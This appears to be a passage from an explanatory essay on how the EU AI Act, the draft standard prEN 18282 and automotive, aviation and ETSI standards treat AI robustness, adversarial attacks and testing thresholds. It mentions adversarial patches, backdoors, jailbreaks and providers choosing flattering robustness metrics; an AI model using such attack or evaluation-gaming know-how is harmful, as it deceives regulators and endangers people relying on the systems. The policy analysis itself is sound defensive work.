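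That reasoning works for a faulty cable but less well for a weakness a network acquired in training. The provider can't control the sunshine or the man with the printed frames, but it trained the network that failed in both cases. If the duty for attacks is lower, a provider would also have a reason to blame an unexplained failure on an attacker. The practical difference may be small, since Nolte and colleagues describe the duty for attacks as only slightly lower. Other articles also moderate both duties by taking the state of the art into account and allowing some remaining risk.

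Paragraph 4 requires technical and organisational measures, while paragraph 5 refers only to technical solutions. Sending doubtful matches to a trained officer is an organisational measure that could catch both men. Nolte and colleagues find it unclear whether paragraph 5 implicitly requires providers to take such measures, although the Act does require them of organisations that use high-risk systems.

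The 2019 ethics guidelines on which the Act builds included resilience to attack under "technical robustness and safety", and a 2020 Commission white paper did much the same. The split appeared in the first draft of the Act, in 2021, which moved attacks to cybersecurity. One of the final Act's recitals (non-binding introductory explanations) still places them under technical robustness. The split also conflicts with the EU's older Cybersecurity Act, whose definition of cybersecurity includes unintentional threats. The conflict matters because a certificate under the older law can count as proof of compliance with Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, as far as it covers them.

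It is also hard to say which vulnerabilities are "AI-specific", and paragraph 5 requires particular measures for those. Nolte and colleagues propose asking whether the vulnerability would disappear if hand-written rules replaced the AI model. Under this test, a pattern computed to mislead one network would probably count as AI-specific. A scarf over the face would not, because it hides the face from any system. Much real evasion works like the scarf, including the cropped and blurred logos on phishing pages. If standards bodies adopted this test, the requirements for AI-specific vulnerabilities might not cover some of the most common attacks, although the general duty in paragraph 5 would still apply to them.

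### Testing a system or its parts

The Act regulates whole systems, while most research on robustness concerns models. Nolte and colleagues interpret Article 15 as requiring providers to assess each component individually and then aggregate the results, but they note that interdependencies between components make this challenging. The two sign classifiers in the previous section show how serious this problem can be, because one attack could often fool both. The Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) takes a safer approach in its 2024 policy brief, *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*. It expects standards to define security objectives mainly for the whole system, because protections for a single model cannot be perfectly effective.

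How robust a system appears also depends on the measure. Researchers often use the gap between a model's accuracy on ordinary inputs and its accuracy on altered ones, and count a smaller gap as better. Suppose model A gets 95 percent of ordinary inputs right and 60 percent under attack, while model B gets 60 and 50 percent. B has the smaller gap, but A is more accurate in both conditions. Nolte and colleagues warn of "robustness hacking", in which a provider picks whichever measure makes its system look best. Reporting both accuracies instead of the gap would prevent this form of it.

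The Act also has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as large language models, that pose a "systemic risk". The law presumes this risk if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Providers of these models must ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" and carry out and document adversarial testing. A recital lists circumvention of safety measures, which would include jailbreaks, among the threats. Nolte and colleagues find no matching duty for accidental failures, so these rules don't require providers to test the models on noisy or unfamiliar inputs.

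### When the duties begin

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Most high-risk duties were due to follow on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to the National Law Review, it entered into force on 27 July 2026, only six days before the original date. As amended, *Article 113* of the Act gives two new dates:

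- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as the police camera.
- 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they belong to products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

The regulation's recitals say that one reason for the delay is that standards were being prepared late. The Council of the EU's *timeline artificial intelligence* describes the new timetable as fixed, which implies that the duties will begin even if the standards are not ready.

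The Omnibus also changed which systems must comply. It moved machinery out of the full high-risk regime, though *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* requires the Commission to write the same requirements into machinery law, to apply by August 2028. The recitals also call for a narrower definition of a safety component. An AI system meant solely for convenience or user assistance doesn't fulfil a safety function just because it is inside a regulated product.

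### The draft standard on cybersecurity

Standards are meant to fill in the detail that Article 15 leaves out. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them, originally by 30 April 2025. A standard becomes a *harmonised standard* once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a provider who follows it complies with the requirements it covers. Providers may comply in other ways, but they then have to show that they meet the requirements.

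The draft standard for paragraph 5 is prEN 18282, which CEN-CENELEC published for comment as *Artificial intelligence* (2026). It covers only risks specific to AI and leaves ordinary computer security to other standards. Providers first identify the circumstances in which people will use the system, then its vulnerabilities, the threats to it and the resulting risks. For each of the five threats in paragraph 5, the draft sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks. Another clause covers threats to generative models.

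The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation compared to a typical or expected input" that causes significantly different and unwanted behaviour. This would exclude a large patch or a pair of sunglasses. The draft also defines *model evasion*, as any attack in which the attacker can alter a system's correct behaviour on specific inputs or classes of inputs. This includes the patch and the sunglasses, but also backdoors. A tester who used only the first definition might run a standard search within a small distance ε and omit the changes that real attackers are more likely to make.

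The clause on adversarial testing requires providers to address several things that earlier evaluations got wrong, including which attacks are relevant, how to design the tests and what to assume about the attacker's knowledge. A separate clause on acceptance criteria shares a single page with two other types of testing and the start of the documentation rules, so it is unlikely to contain thresholds for every kind of high-risk system.

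According to its scope, the draft nevertheless provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution is adequate. Two of its principles weaken this claim. A provider may replace a technique that is not reasonably attainable with another measure if it justifies the choice in the technical documentation. The draft also offers no guarantee against all possible attacks, which is realistic given the evidence on testing. As a result, much will depend on how closely an assessor examines the provider's justification.

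The enquiry, in which national standards bodies collect comments, opened on 7 May 2026. In Germany it ran until 15 July, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the national listing. CEN-CENELEC planned to publish the standard on 12 January 2027 and listed the draft as not harmonised. If the committee keeps to that date, providers of systems like the police camera will have less than 11 months to apply the standard before their duties begin. The Commission also still has to assess and cite it.

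A separate draft, prEN 18229-2, covers accuracy and robustness. The JRC expects a robustness standard to specify the conditions under which providers test their systems and to help them choose measures that suit the intended use. The division between the two drafts follows the Act but departs from ISO/IEC 22989, the international vocabulary for AI, which defines robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances, and so includes attacks. Unless the two drafts refer to each other, two teams may separately test for a weakness that either sunshine or an attacker can trigger, or each may leave it to the other.

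### Cars, aircraft and voluntary standards

The AI Act leaves cars and aircraft mainly to their own approval laws, although the Commission must take requirements such as Article 15 into account when it writes new rules under those laws. The car industry's standards therefore apply more directly to the stop sign example, and they also separate accidents from attacks.

ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when nothing in a car has broken but a system's intended function is not good enough, such as when a camera misreads a snowy sign. The manufacturer sets a criterion for acceptable risk and collects evidence, such as scenario tests and driving data, that the car meets it. The standard excludes cybersecurity threats, which ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) covers. Under that standard, engineers identify what an attacker could damage, trace the possible attack paths and rate how feasible each one is.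 They can rate feasibility by the time, expertise, knowledge, equipment and opportunity an attack needs.

These factors resemble the "effort" that Littlewood and colleagues proposed as a measure of security. A feasibility rating based on them can change even if the car does not. For example, computing a sticker pattern takes skill and knowledge of the network, but once someone has published the pattern, an attacker needs only a printer to use it. Engineers would then have to raise the rating and reconsider the risk.

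ISO 21448 covers the kind of weakness that the stickers exploit, but it excludes the means they use. The safety team may know most about the weakness, while the security team may be more used to thinking about software and networks than about road signs. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), a specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles, requires the kind of structured safety argument described in the previous section. That argument would be a natural place to connect the safety and security analyses.

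Part 1 of ISO/IEC 24029 (2021) surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks, and Part 2 (2023) gives a methodology for the formal ones. The standard does not separate accidents from attacks. A formal proof covers every input in a stated range, whether weather or an attacker produced it, but the engineer still has to justify the range.

ETSI, a European telecommunications standards body, published baseline security requirements for AI in 2025 and later turned them into a European Standard, EN 304 223. The 13 principles include a requirement that developers test models for security before releasing them. In the United States, NIST's taxonomy of attacks and its draft cybersecurity profile for AI are both voluntary. The December 2025 draft helps organisations set priorities.

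The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) 2024 concept paper lists objectives for machine learning that require an applicant to verify that a trained model is stable under small changes to its inputs and robust in adverse conditions, and to assess information-security risks separately. Aviation's requirement that a catastrophic failure should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours applies only to accidental failures of the aircraft's systems. Separate rules cover deliberate interference and set no comparable number.

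| Document | Threshold | What it prescribes | Evidence that would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | None | Results, in general terms | Tests and documents that justify the declared levels |
| prEN 18282 (draft) | Unlikely to be general | A process, with types of measure and test | Risk analysis, adversarial tests and reasons for any alternatives |
| ISO 21448 | Set by the manufacturer | A process | Scenario tests and driving data that meet the criterion |
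| ISO/PAS 8800 | Set by the manufacturer | A process | A supported safety argument |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | None | A process for rating risks | Threat analysis and a cybersecurity case |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | None | A method | A proof of a stated property over a stated range |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | None | Baseline practices | Records of security tests and other controls |
| NIST guidance | None | Nothing compulsory | None required |
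| EASA concept paper | None for attacks | Objectives | Verification results and a security risk assessment |

None of these documents sets a general minimum for accuracy under attack.

### The dispute over thresholds

Supporters of thresholds can argue that a provider is unlikely to fail a requirement to be "appropriate" if it also chooses the test. The same attack gave very different results in two software libraries, so a provider could follow a documented process, use the weaker version and declare an impressive figure. For many systems that are high-risk because of their use, the provider also assesses its own compliance. In its impact assessment, quoted by Nolte and colleagues, the Commission justified the legal requirements partly by the need for "substandard operators" to improve. These operators are the most likely to choose a lenient test, and a common minimum would prevent that.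 With a common minimum, a small company would also know when it had done enough.

Google's rules for Android phones already set such a number. They put a face or fingerprint lock in the strongest class only if it accepts fakes no more than 7 percent of the time. This limit works because testers know which fakes to make (photographs, masks and false fingers) and the lock performs only one task.

The JRC doubts that standards can prescribe accuracy thresholds, or a way of measuring robustness, for every high-risk system. A network that detects tumours and one that ranks job applicants have different inputs, different attackers and different consequences when they fail. A sensible threshold is hard to choose even for small images, where researchers agree on the test. On CIFAR-10, no known network would meet a minimum of 90 percent accuracy under attack, while a minimum of 70 percent would allow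 networks that an attacker can fool on more than a quarter of images.

A threshold could also make networks worse. If the law required 72 percent accuracy under AutoAttack, the fourth-placed network on RobustBench would fail. Its developer could make it pass by adding MeanSparse, even though the adaptive attack showed that this step makes the network easier to fool.

Nolte and colleagues want standards to define the required levels of robustness and cybersecurity, but leave specific thresholds to future work and acknowledge that standards can lag behind technology. This lag is a particular problem with attacks, because a new one can suddenly put a system below the required level.

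These objections are much weaker for accidental failures. If a regulator allowed an error rate of 1 percent, a provider could show with 95 percent confidence that its system met the limit by running 299 tests, drawn at random from the conditions of use, without an error. The regulator would still have to choose a suitable rate for each use and check that the sample was fair, but the result would not depend on anyone's skill at finding errors. Numerical thresholds therefore suit paragraph 4 better than paragraph 5.

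For attacks, a standard could set minimum requirements for the test instead of the result. It could require independent testers, full access to the model, adaptive attacks, a minimum number of working days and a new test after any important discovery. The provider would then publish the testers' success rate. Such a rule would go out of date more slowly than a list of attacks, and the factors in ISO/SAE 21434 already provide terms for describing the effort. However, an incompetent team can spend 50 days testing and find nothing. The JRC wants standards to define how competent assessors must be, and for attacks that requirement may matter more than the number of days.
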